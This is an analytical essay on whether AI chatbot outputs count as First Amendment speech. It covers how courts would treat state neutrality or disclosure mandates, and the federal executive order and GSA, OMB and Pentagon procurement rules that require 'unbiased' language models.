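The First Amendment forbids American governments from abridging "the freedom of speech". It doesn't restrict companies, so OpenAI may give ChatGPT whatever political slant it likes. But if a legislature orders OpenAI to change that slant, and ChatGPT's answers count as speech, the government has to defend the order in court under a demanding test.

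As of early December 2026, no US appeals court appears to have ruled on whether a model's outputs count as speech protected by the First Amendment. Any forecast therefore has to rely on a few trial-court decisions and on older cases about newspapers, parades and social-media feeds.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Software has no constitutional rights, so a claim to free speech has to belong to some person or company connected with the answer.

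The user has the simplest free-speech claim. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet, edits the draft and hands it out is speaking, just as if she had typed every word. But that claim covers only text that users adopt as their own, and many people who ask chatbots questions never publish anything.

Developers claim that building a model is a form of editing. In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) likens an AI company to a newspaper editor because it selects the training data, sets the training objectives and designs the guardrails. He argues that Gemini's pictures caused an uproar against Google because people took them for opinions that Google controlled. People also get angry with a car maker whose brakes fail, so anger alone doesn't show that a product is speech. His point about the company's choices is stronger, since system prompts and written guides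 for raters are plainly attempts to decide what readers will see.

Readers also have First Amendment rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on those rights to strike down a law that let the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) applies the same reasoning to a patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis. If the state restricts the answer, she loses information she was looking for, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

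The first court to face these arguments, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, did not settle them. A mother sued the maker of the Character.AI app after her teenage son, who had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, took his own life. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, comparing its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were.

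The ruling was narrower than a finding that chatbots have no free-speech protection, though many people read it that way. Conway ruled early in the case, before hearing any evidence, and faulted the company for listing similar media without explaining why the similarity mattered. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", as AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* noted. A defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal of such a ruling, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, and the parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. The issue has since come up again in a suit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026 a victim's widow told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says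 Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### The social-media precedent

In the closest precedent, *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove, rank or label users' posts. The Texas law was, in effect, a neutrality requirement for social media. It forbade platforms to "censor" a post because of its viewpoint, and Texas officials passed it because they thought platforms' feeds were skewed against conservatives.

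The Court sent both cases back because the challengers had attacked the laws as a whole, but the lower courts had considered the laws' effects only on feeds like Facebook's, and not on services such as email or direct messages. The majority still explained why Texas would probably lose over the feeds. Selecting and arranging other people's posts is expressive, even when a platform accepts almost everything and excludes only a few messages. The majority also said that a state may not interfere to improve the balance of opinion, calling it "no job for government" to "un-bias" private expression. Barthold concedes that this part of the opinion was not strictly necessary to the result, although a majority joined it and wrote it to guide the lower courts.

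A chatbot composes new text, whereas a feed arranges posts that other people wrote. If arranging posts is expressive, composing text should be even more so, provided that somebody is expressing something through it. Facebook's algorithms enforced written standards that listed the messages it disfavoured. The majority left algorithms that only follow users' behaviour out of its ruling. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* infers from its footnote on this point that at least five justices agreed to leave out any ranking unconnected to a platform's content rules.

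Justice Amy Coney Barrett explored that gap in a separate opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes. She wrote that if people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate, the First Amendment protects that decision even if an algorithm they built to find the posts does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows users whatever they will probably like. She also doubted whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model decide what is hateful.

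Her examples were questions, but judges have built on them, as Conway did in *Garcia*. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila, in San Jose, refused to block a California law restricting personalised feeds for children. Techdirt's scathing *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) quotes his finding that Meta, YouTube and TikTok had not shown that their feeds were "expressive". In his view, using an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities" to predict what will interest a user is not an expressive judgement.

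AI models fall on both sides of Barrett's distinction. When a developer instructs its model to present several views on abortion, people have made the choice and the model carries it out. An unintended political lean from the training data looks more like the case whose protection she doubted. Outside tests seldom reveal intent, so a developer that wants protection under her approach may have to prove in court that it intended the views in its model's output.

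### Forced speech and the tests courts apply

Courts treat an order to say something much like an order to keep quiet. In the leading case, *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked their record. The Court expressed some sympathy with the complaint that a few media owners could manipulate public opinion, but it held that the choice of what to print belongs to editors. The law suppressed nothing and would have given readers more opinions, but the justices worried that editors would respond by avoiding controversy.

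In *Hurley* (1995), the Court ruled unanimously that Massachusetts could not use its anti-discrimination law to make the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group, because each contingent alters what the parade expresses. *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) is perhaps closer to the situation of a chatbot, because it concerned words made to order for a customer. The Court ruled that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. In both cases, the state could not rewrite a private speaker's message, even for the important aim of equal treatment.

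The state may, however, force a business to host other people's speech where the business is not expressing anything itself. California could make a shopping centre admit people handing out pamphlets, and Congress could make law schools admit military recruiters. The majority in *Moody* noted that a law school might be expressive in its classrooms but not in its recruiting service. Likewise, a model might be protected when it answers questions about the death penalty but not when it sorts invoices.

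Once a court finds that a law regulates speech, it chooses a test for whether the law is constitutional, and that choice often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) distinguish three such tests in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that depend on what the speech says, including most orders to speak | A compelling interest and narrowly tailored means | The law falls |
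| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* review | Required disclosures in commerce | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" content, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

Commercial speech mainly means speech that proposes a sale. A chatbot's answer about immigration does not become commercial speech because the user pays for a subscription, just as a novel does not become commercial speech because it is sold.

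### Two invented statutes

Suppose one state passes a Fair Depiction Act, which requires image generators to show people in any occupation in proportion to the state's make-up by race and sex, unless the user asks otherwise. A neighbouring state passes a Balanced Answers Act, which requires chatbots to give both sides of any contested political question and favour neither. One developer sells its models in both states. Its content policy is to leave a request for a picture of a doctor as the user wrote it, and to answer questions about the death penalty with whichever argument its model rates as better.

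To check whether the developer has complied, each state must examine what the pictures show or what arguments the answers contain. Both laws therefore depend on content, which points to strict scrutiny. Both also force the developer to include material it would have left out, as Florida's law did to newspapers and Massachusetts's order did to the parade's organizers.

A state that regulates stereotyped pictures would argue that they harm the people they misrepresent, while a state that regulates slanted chatbots would argue that they distort elections. Supporters of one law might be outraged by the other, but both laws rest on the claim that private companies are producing the wrong mix of expression and officials should correct it. The majority in *Moody* rejected that justification, so both laws are at risk.

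The first state could defend its law as a measure against discrimination, but *Hurley* and *303 Creative* are obstacles if the law works by changing a message. The second could point out that its law is even-handed and only adds speech, but the same was true of the right-of-reply law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Tornillo*. The second state's law might even reduce political speech if developers complied by making their models refuse to answer.

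Even with a compelling interest, each state would have to show that no less intrusive measure would work. A state could instead commission its own model, publish test results for private ones, or pay for media education. If either state required officials to approve a model before release, the developer could also object that this was a prior restraint, which courts presume to be invalid. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue against protection for AI outputs in *Intentionally Unintentional*, but they accept that licensing might count as a prior restraint if the outputs were speech.

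A developer would do best to challenge either law as it applies to a particular product. To challenge the whole law, it would have to show that the law's invalid applications were substantial compared with the valid ones, and a court might consider every product the law covered, including invoice-sorting tools and coding assistants.

Barthold accepts that governments may still regulate AI companies' data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, and may forbid employers from using a model to discriminate in hiring. EPIC, a privacy group that reads *Moody* more narrowly, argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that competition and consumer choice might justify rules that the goal of "balance" cannot. Other doctrines apply when the government sets conditions on what it buys or informally pressures a company. xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI act raises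 separate questions about anti-discrimination law.

### The case for letting the state decide

All of this assumes that a model's output is speech, which Atkinson and colleagues deny. They argue that the First Amendment protects communication by someone who means something, whereas a language model only predicts text and means nothing by it. On this view, the output has no speaker and is not speech, so users have no First Amendment right to receive it. They also argue that protecting it would not serve the purposes of free speech, such as self-expression and self-government, and would make it harder for governments to deal with misinformation and other harms.

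They add that no binding American decision protects anything made without significant, intentional human involvement. They cite, among other cases, a 1983 appeal about Blackie, a talking cat, in which the judges declined to hear a free speech claim on the cat's behalf.

Lyons replies that courts have never required a human author. They protect corporate, anonymous and fictional speech, as well as video games in which the player's moves determine what happens on the screen. Both claims about precedent can be true, because no court has demanded proof of a human author, but none had reason to ask. A person wrote every corporate press release, every line that a game character speaks and the communist pamphlets of 1965. The precedents therefore do not settle the matter, and a judge would have to decide whether the author's intention or the effect on the reader matters more.

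Barthold answers that judges could not apply a test of human choice. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and an editor may pick an article by tossing a coin. Barthold would protect any expressive product if a person made some choice at any point in producing it. His rule avoids awkward inquiries into motive, but people make choices in creating almost any program that displays words, so it would leave very little outside the First Amendment.

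The dispute over whether model output is speech matters less for content mandates than for lawsuits like *Garcia*. Atkinson and colleagues confine their argument to general-purpose models and concede that the more a developer directs a model, the more likely some protection becomes. A content mandate regulates that direction. The Balanced Answers Act would make the developer's staff write the state's idea of balance into prompts and training guides, where Atkinson and colleagues' theory helps the state least. But they add that an insignificant filter cannot turn non-speech into speech, so a court that agreed with them might still treat a required filter as a change to a machine.

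**The common-carrier argument** accepts that a model's output consists of words but denies that the words are the developer's. A telephone company must connect every caller, and nobody thinks it agrees with what callers say. Supporters argue that AI companies should likewise not be allowed to favour one side, because a few of them now provide a service that much of the population uses to find information and write, and a user who orders an essay regards it as her own. Supporters can also cite *Red Lion* (1969), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring broadcasters to cover public issues in a balanced way, partly for the sake of the audience. The Court has come no closer to approving a neutrality requirement. The case shows that listeners' rights can be a reason to uphold a mandate as well as a reason to strike one down.

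But *Red Lion* depended on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and the Court refused to extend its reasoning to newspapers five years later. Barthold thinks the scarcity reasoning was wrong even for broadcasting. Chatbots have no comparable limit, and rival models with different slants already exist. The comparison with telephones might justify requiring a company to serve Democrats and Republicans on the same terms, but it doesn't support requiring neutral outputs, because a carrier transmits its customers' words unchanged and no telephone law has ever required calls to be balanced.

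A more modest argument treats a model's outputs as the behaviour of a product. States have long regulated unsafe products, and a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable teenager to harm himself is more like a defective machine than a newspaper. Barthold objects that books and films are products too, and that regulating the words a product exists to produce is regulating speech. His objection seems too sweeping for cases about physical injury, where the alleged defect might be a missing age check or a failure to stop a dangerous conversation. It is much stronger against the two invented statutes. Under the Balanced Answers Act, the "defect" would be that an answer favours one side, and a court would have to judge an opinion to find it.

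Megan Iorio of EPIC took a middle position at a panel where Barthold spoke for NetChoice, the trade association that brought *Moody*. She accepted that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, and said the largest First Amendment danger in this area is probably officials' wish to control which viewpoints people see (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026, transcript). Someone could therefore favour suits like *Garcia* and still expect both invented statutes to fail.

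### Laws that only require disclosure

A state could leave the developer's content policy alone and require the company to describe it. This too compels speech, but courts often apply the *Zauderer* test, which is easier for the state to meet and is named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising. States have required calorie counts and health warnings under that test.

The test has become less dependable since the Supreme Court decided *NIFLA v. Becerra* in 2018. California had required pregnancy centres that oppose abortion to post notices about available services. The Court held that the state could not rely on *Zauderer* because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies now try to show that many required statements are controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists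 disagree about the risk.

Two lawsuits by X, Elon Musk's social network, show how unsettled the test is. California had required social-media companies to report on their content moderation in categories the state chose, including hate speech, racism and misinformation. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked the requirement under strict scrutiny. The judges suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing policies, but they objected that California's law made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" on the state's terms.

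New York passed a similar law in December 2024, and X sued again. *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Judge John Cronan dismissed the case in August 2026 and barred X from amending its complaint. He found that the law required "purely factual and uncontroversial information". He wrote that Burger King chooses to sell food with more calories than a salad chain does, but the calorie count is still a fact. The comparison fits disclosures of whether a company has a rule on hate speech and how many posts it removed. It fits less well if the company must first accept the state's view of what hate speech is, which was the Ninth Circuit's concern. A trial judge in New York does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, so both rulings can stand unless a higher court intervenes.

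The first appellate ruling on disclosure by AI developers will probably come from xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data on 12 topics, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare models. He applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the less strict *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning.

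xAI had argued that California's real aim was to root out certain kinds of bias. Bernal answered that the talk of bias came from a supporter's testimony, and that nothing in the statute requires disclosures about bias or tries to steer outputs. A law that did either could not be defended on that ground. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state has since told the appeals court that the summaries help people assess where a model's biases might come from.

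The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources would tell rivals what data to collect. The privacy group S.T.O.P. compares the summaries to an ingredient label. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws.

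In another case that month, the same court allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked the requirement to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. That result is consistent with Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice that legislators ask companies for facts rather than judgements on contested matters.

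On that advice, a law requiring developers to publish their system prompts or their guides for raters would have a fair chance of being upheld, because the documents already exist and the state would add no opinion of its own. Companies that keep them secret would still argue, as xAI does about its data, that publication gives away trade secrets. A law requiring developers to report how far a model leans left or right would be riskier, because they would have to adopt the state's definition of neutrality to do so.

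Courts also consider how much detail a law requires companies to disclose. Florida's social-media law required a "thorough rationale" within seven days for every post a platform removed. A federal appeals court thought this unduly burdensome for companies that make millions of such decisions a day, and the Supreme Court in *Moody* told the lower courts to examine the burden again. A state law requiring chatbots to justify each refusal to answer would face the same objection.

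## May the government refuse to buy a model that is not neutral?

The government has far more freedom when it buys a model than when it regulates one. Nobody has a right to sell software to the Department of Agriculture, which may turn down a model for being slow, expensive or bad at arithmetic. It is less clear whether the department may turn one down for its political slant, especially if that leads the developer to change the product everyone else uses.

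### What the executive order requires

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only large language models "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be neutral and nonpartisan and bars it from slanting its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

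Under the second sentence of the neutrality principle, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Because of the word "intentionally", a lean that the model picked up by accident from its training data does not breach this sentence, however large. The exception for prompted judgments covers a speech against the death penalty that an official asked for.

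"Readily accessible" seems to cover a developer who openly describes the slant it has built in. The order supports this reading elsewhere by requiring the government's guidance to let vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. Read this way, the order mainly forbids hidden slants, such as a secret instruction to add "diverse" to users' requests. But the sentence before the one containing "readily accessible" demands neutrality without exception, so a chatbot that openly favoured conservatives or progressives could comply with the later sentence and still violate the earlier one.

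The order's description of DEI is also hard to apply. It includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, which any buyer would want to avoid, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose a health official asks a model why Black women in the United States die from pregnancy more often than white women. Some of the research discusses racism as a cause. If the model reports this research, it uses a concept on the order's list, but leaving it out makes the answer incomplete, which is a problem under the first principle.

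If an agency ends a contract because the vendor did not make the model comply within a reasonable time, the vendor must pay for removing the system.

### What vendors must hand over

On 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued instructions for carrying out the order. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI".

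Agencies must request four things from anyone selling a language model:

- the policy on acceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, training steps that affect factual accuracy, and the results of bias tests. It may ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, which would include Colorado and the European Union. Where practicable, agencies should not demand sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a competitor could use to copy the model.

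Vought does not define ideological dogma, choose a test or set a passing score. Large developers already publish most of the four required items, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work. The items also reveal little about whether a model is neutral. An acceptable-use policy and a user guide would not show that a model argues only one side of the death penalty debate, and a model card would show it only if the developer had tested for it and reported the result.

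New solicitations had to include the principles immediately. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report violations. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there. It does not require agencies to apply them to models they get under a free open-source licence. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

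Under one instruction, agencies should label the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to terminate a vendor's contract for default. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly obtains payment through a material falsehood. A vendor that certifies its model as neutral therefore has reason to worry about what "neutral" means.

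The order applies only to language models, although its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Vought asks agencies to use the same guidance, where practicable, when they buy image, voice and other generative tools.

### Three versions of a contract clause

Many agencies buy software through contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates for the whole government, so GSA's wording determines what the principles mean for many vendors. GSA published draft clauses in March and June 2026 and issued a version for use in the autumn.

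| | March draft | June draft | Autumn version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort required | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | The contractor must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Neutrality | Required, with DEI named as a dogma | Required, without naming DEI | No general duty |
| Factual answers | Truthful, accurate and objective | The same | Accurate and objective, acknowledging uncertainty |
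| Government tests | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but GSA must reveal them if it penalises a vendor for bias | Still allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no stated cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets | At most 25% of the affected order |

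The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the executive order in one respect. It repeated the ban on intentionally encoded judgments but left out the exception for judgments that the user requested or could readily see. Openly disclosing a slant would therefore have given a vendor no defence under the draft, as it would have under the order. The draft also barred systems from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. Four civil-liberties and democracy groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), objected in their comments that this could force vendors to provide outputs regardless of the risk.

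GSA removed the rule on refusals in June. The June draft was stricter only on neutrality, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* by the Jenner & Block lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026). It dropped the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor could no longer excuse a biased model by pointing to its supplier's ordinary commercial practices. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the draft's list of ways a vendor might introduce a slant, which includes the selection of training data, fine-tuning, the sources a model retrieves and system prompts. The list covered nearly every stage at which a developer makes choices, but GSA did not explain how a contracting officer would determine whether a slant introduced at any of them was intentional.

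The autumn version dropped most of this, including the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. It requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), published by the news site FedScoop. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it at once, and it became mandatory on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service and formal rulemaking is still to come.

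Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is, both technically and contractually. But GSA can still request documents and testing methods related to the principles. The executive order also remains in force and requires each federal contract for a language model to include the principles, so an agency that relies on GSA's clause alone may not fully comply.

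The most troublesome phrase in the new clause is "unsolicited ideological content", but it has a sensible narrow reading. If an official asks for a summary of a cyberattack and the model adds a paragraph on immigration policy, that paragraph is unsolicited and the official has good reason to complain. If the official asks about immigration, some political content is part of the answer. On this reading, the test would resemble the order's exception for judgments that users request.

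The published accounts of the clause include no definition, though, so a tester could read it more broadly. For example, a tester might object to the answer about deaths in pregnancy because the official asked about causes but not about racism. Corynne McSherry of EFF worries that officials could use the phrase to label certain content ideological and then refuse to work with a company that produces it. The clause also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, so a vendor could lose business before anyone settles what the words mean.

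### What the sellers objected to

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, supported the administration's aim of using more AI but called the June draft's neutrality terms unworkable. It argued that "nonpartisan" and "neutral" are too unclear for engineers to turn into technical measures that work reliably whatever a user types. It also said the draft contradicted itself, because it required contractors to reduce bias but seemed to forbid the filters they might use to do so.

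The Alliance's most practical complaint was about the secret tests. A company cannot design a product to meet a standard it has never seen, and different agencies might grade the same model differently. The Alliance asked GSA to use public benchmarks and give notice before testing. Secrecy stops developers from training models just to pass the tests, but GSA could have addressed both concerns by publishing its definitions, scoring rules and some sample questions while keeping the test questions secret.

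Many federal contractors resell access to another company's model or build a product on top of it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, argued that these companies "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The data company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

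These companies have an interest in avoiding liability, but OMB had already warned agencies in its memorandum that a reseller may have little information about a model and little power to change it. GSA's June draft required contractors to "ensure" neutrality anyway.

Some vendors may also face conflicting demands from different governments. *GSA's New AI Clause*, a commentary on the March draft by the law firm Baker Botts, warned that companies' programmes to test for demographic bias, which state laws increasingly require, might be treated as prohibited ideological content. The June draft dropped DEI and the autumn version dropped the ban on ideological judgments, which made this less likely. The risk remains because an agency can still ask what a vendor changed to satisfy a state.

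GSA accepted the industry's request for a "reasonable efforts" standard and limited removal costs, but it kept its own tests. On a $2 million order, a vendor could owe at most $500,000 for removal.

### The Pentagon keeps the principles

About three weeks after GSA released its clause, the Pentagon took a different approach. In a memorandum dated 20 October 2026, its contracting-policy chief, John Tenaglia, reminded purchasing officials that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates attached to the memorandum. The office that needs a model uses the first to record which documents the vendor should provide. The second is standard wording for solicitations, and the third is wording for the contract.

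Officials may adapt the wording of the mandatory terms to the risk of each purchase, so a tool that sorts spare parts could have quite different terms from one that drafts public statements. The Pentagon also buys heavily through GSA's contracts, according to the Business Software Alliance. A vendor could therefore sell the same model through one GSA contract and promise neutrality to the Army but only reasonable efforts at accuracy to the Department of Agriculture.

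### The government as speaker and customer

The First Amendment does not require the government to be neutral when it speaks. A health department may advertise against smoking without also paying for an advertisement in favour of it. If the Department of Veterans Affairs puts a chatbot on its website to explain benefits, it can argue that the answers are its own speech and that it may choose a model whose answers it likes. It could make the same argument about a tool that employees use to draft official letters.

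This defence does not depend on the purchasing rule being neutral. The First Amendment would probably allow an administration to buy a chatbot that argued for its policies on its own website, though other laws might not, such as the restrictions on propaganda that Congress regularly attaches to agencies' budgets. So critics who point out that the executive order singles out one ideology have a good objection to its claim of neutrality, but a weaker constitutional argument than they would have against a law governing private chatbots.

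The Supreme Court has given the government similar freedom when it pays private organisations to run a programme. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), clinics that received federal money for family planning challenged rules that barred the funded projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The Court upheld the rules by five votes to four. It reasoned that the government may pay for one activity without paying for another, and stressed that the clinics could still provide and advocate abortion through separate programmes. By analogy, an agency may specify what a model tells the agency's own users, as long as the vendor remains free to sell something different to other customers.

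*National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) helps the government answer the objection that "objectivity" and "nonpartisan" are too vague, because the Court upheld a standard at least as vague. Congress had instructed the agency to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when it awarded grants to artists. Four performance artists challenged the provision and lost, eight votes to one. The Court thought such vague wording might be unacceptable in a criminal law but was more tolerant of it when the government was choosing what to fund.

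In *Finley*, however, the Court read the decency provision as a factor to consider, and warned that the case would be different if officials used subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured views. An artist who failed to win a grant only went without the money, whereas a vendor that loses a contract over neutrality may have to pay for removing its system, and may face a fraud claim if it promised neutrality. *Finley* therefore better supports using neutrality as a preference among bidders than imposing heavy penalties under an undefined standard.

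*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) gives some protection to companies that already have government contracts. A rubbish hauler in Kansas said that his county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect contractors from such retaliation. It left open whether this protection extends to those bidding for a first contract. An agency would have a much weaker case if it dropped a working model because the developer's chief executive had criticised the president than if it dropped the model for giving inaccurate answers.

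### Where a condition reaches too far

The government may not use its money to control what a recipient says outside the programme it pays for. Lawyers call such a restriction an unconstitutional condition, meaning that the government offers a benefit or contract only to those who give up a constitutional right.

The leading modern case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help and restrict what they said in work they paid for themselves. The Court struck the condition down by six votes to two. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to make an organisation adopt the government's view as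 its own. The condition did that, because an organisation could not profess a belief when it spent federal money and deny it the rest of the time.

The Court admitted that it is not always easy to tell a condition that defines a programme from one that reaches outside it. A few purchasing terms show how the distinction might apply to AI:

| Hypothetical term | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agency's benefits chatbot must not give political opinions | Lawful, because the term covers only the agency's own service |
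| The vendor must supply a system prompt requiring balanced answers for federal users | Probably lawful, because the vendor can use a different prompt elsewhere |
| The vendor must train the model it sells to the agency without ideological judgments | Uncertain if the vendor sells the same model to the public |
| The vendor must make every model it sells neutral | Probably unlawful, because the term controls products the government is not buying |
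| The vendor must declare that it opposes DEI | Probably unlawful, for the reason the Court gave in 2013 |

The executive order contains neither of the last two terms, and it says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. The dispute is therefore likely to be about the third.

### One model for every customer

Developers often sell the same underlying model to consumers, companies and the government. A federal condition can therefore affect the other customers too, if the developer complies by changing the shared model rather than only the government's version.

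A system prompt is easy to confine to one customer. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that instructing models to be neutral reduced the slant that readers saw. A developer could put a similar instruction only in its federal product and keep selling the old version to everyone else, much as the clinics in *Rust* could offer other services separately. If agencies accept this as compliance, the constitutional objection is weak.

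Training is harder to keep separate for federal and public models. The order applies to how developers have "developed" a model, and GSA's autumn clause covers how a contractor designs and trains it. If an agency decided that a system prompt only hid a slant in the underlying model, the developer might have to fine-tune a separate federal version and test and update it alongside the public one. If the agency objected to the original training data, the developer might have to train a second model almost from scratch. A developer that could not afford that would have to change the model for everyone or stop selling to the government.

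*FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984) offers some support to a developer in that position. Congress had barred public broadcasting stations that took federal grants from airing editorials. The Court struck down the ban, partly because even a station that got only 1% of its income from the grants had to stop editorialising, and could not use its other income to pay for editorials separately. A developer that earned 1% of its revenue from agencies could make a similar argument if it could comply only by changing the model that brought in the other 99%.

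The government would answer that every large customer influences what its suppliers make. If federal agencies bought only fuel-efficient cars, manufacturers might redesign the cars they sell to everybody, but the agencies would not have regulated private drivers. The public stations could not lawfully editorialise while they took the grants, whereas nothing in the executive order forbids a developer from selling a second, slanted model. The expense of making a second model comes from how the company builds its products.

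The government probably has the stronger argument as long as agencies accept a separate prompt, fine-tuned version or disclosure. Its argument would be much weaker if officials rejected every solution that left the public product unchanged, because they would struggle to explain why a separate federal version did not meet their needs. The March draft came closer to rejecting such solutions than the autumn version does, since it treated a slant as a breach even when the vendor disclosed it.

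No court appears to have ruled on the order by early December 2026. Vendors may prefer negotiating with a customer to suing it, particularly after persuading GSA to change its terms. A lawsuit might also rest entirely on grounds other than the First Amendment. Palantir, for example, has argued that GSA lacks the authority to issue a governmentwide rule and that the June draft was incompatible with ordinary commercial practice.

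### The case for the rule and the case against it

The administration mainly argues that an agency should not pay for a model that sacrifices accuracy to a social agenda, because public employees and citizens will rely on AI for information. This argument is persuasive for factual errors. An official who asks who signed the Declaration of Independence needs the right names, and the agency buying the model may insist that it provide them.

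The argument about hidden judgments is also reasonable. A federal employee who doesn't know that a model has a slant can't allow for it and may copy it into a briefing. Requiring vendors to disclose system prompts and test results would help, without requiring officials to decide what the neutral answer is. Disclosure would miss slants that the developer had not noticed, so agencies would still need to run tests.

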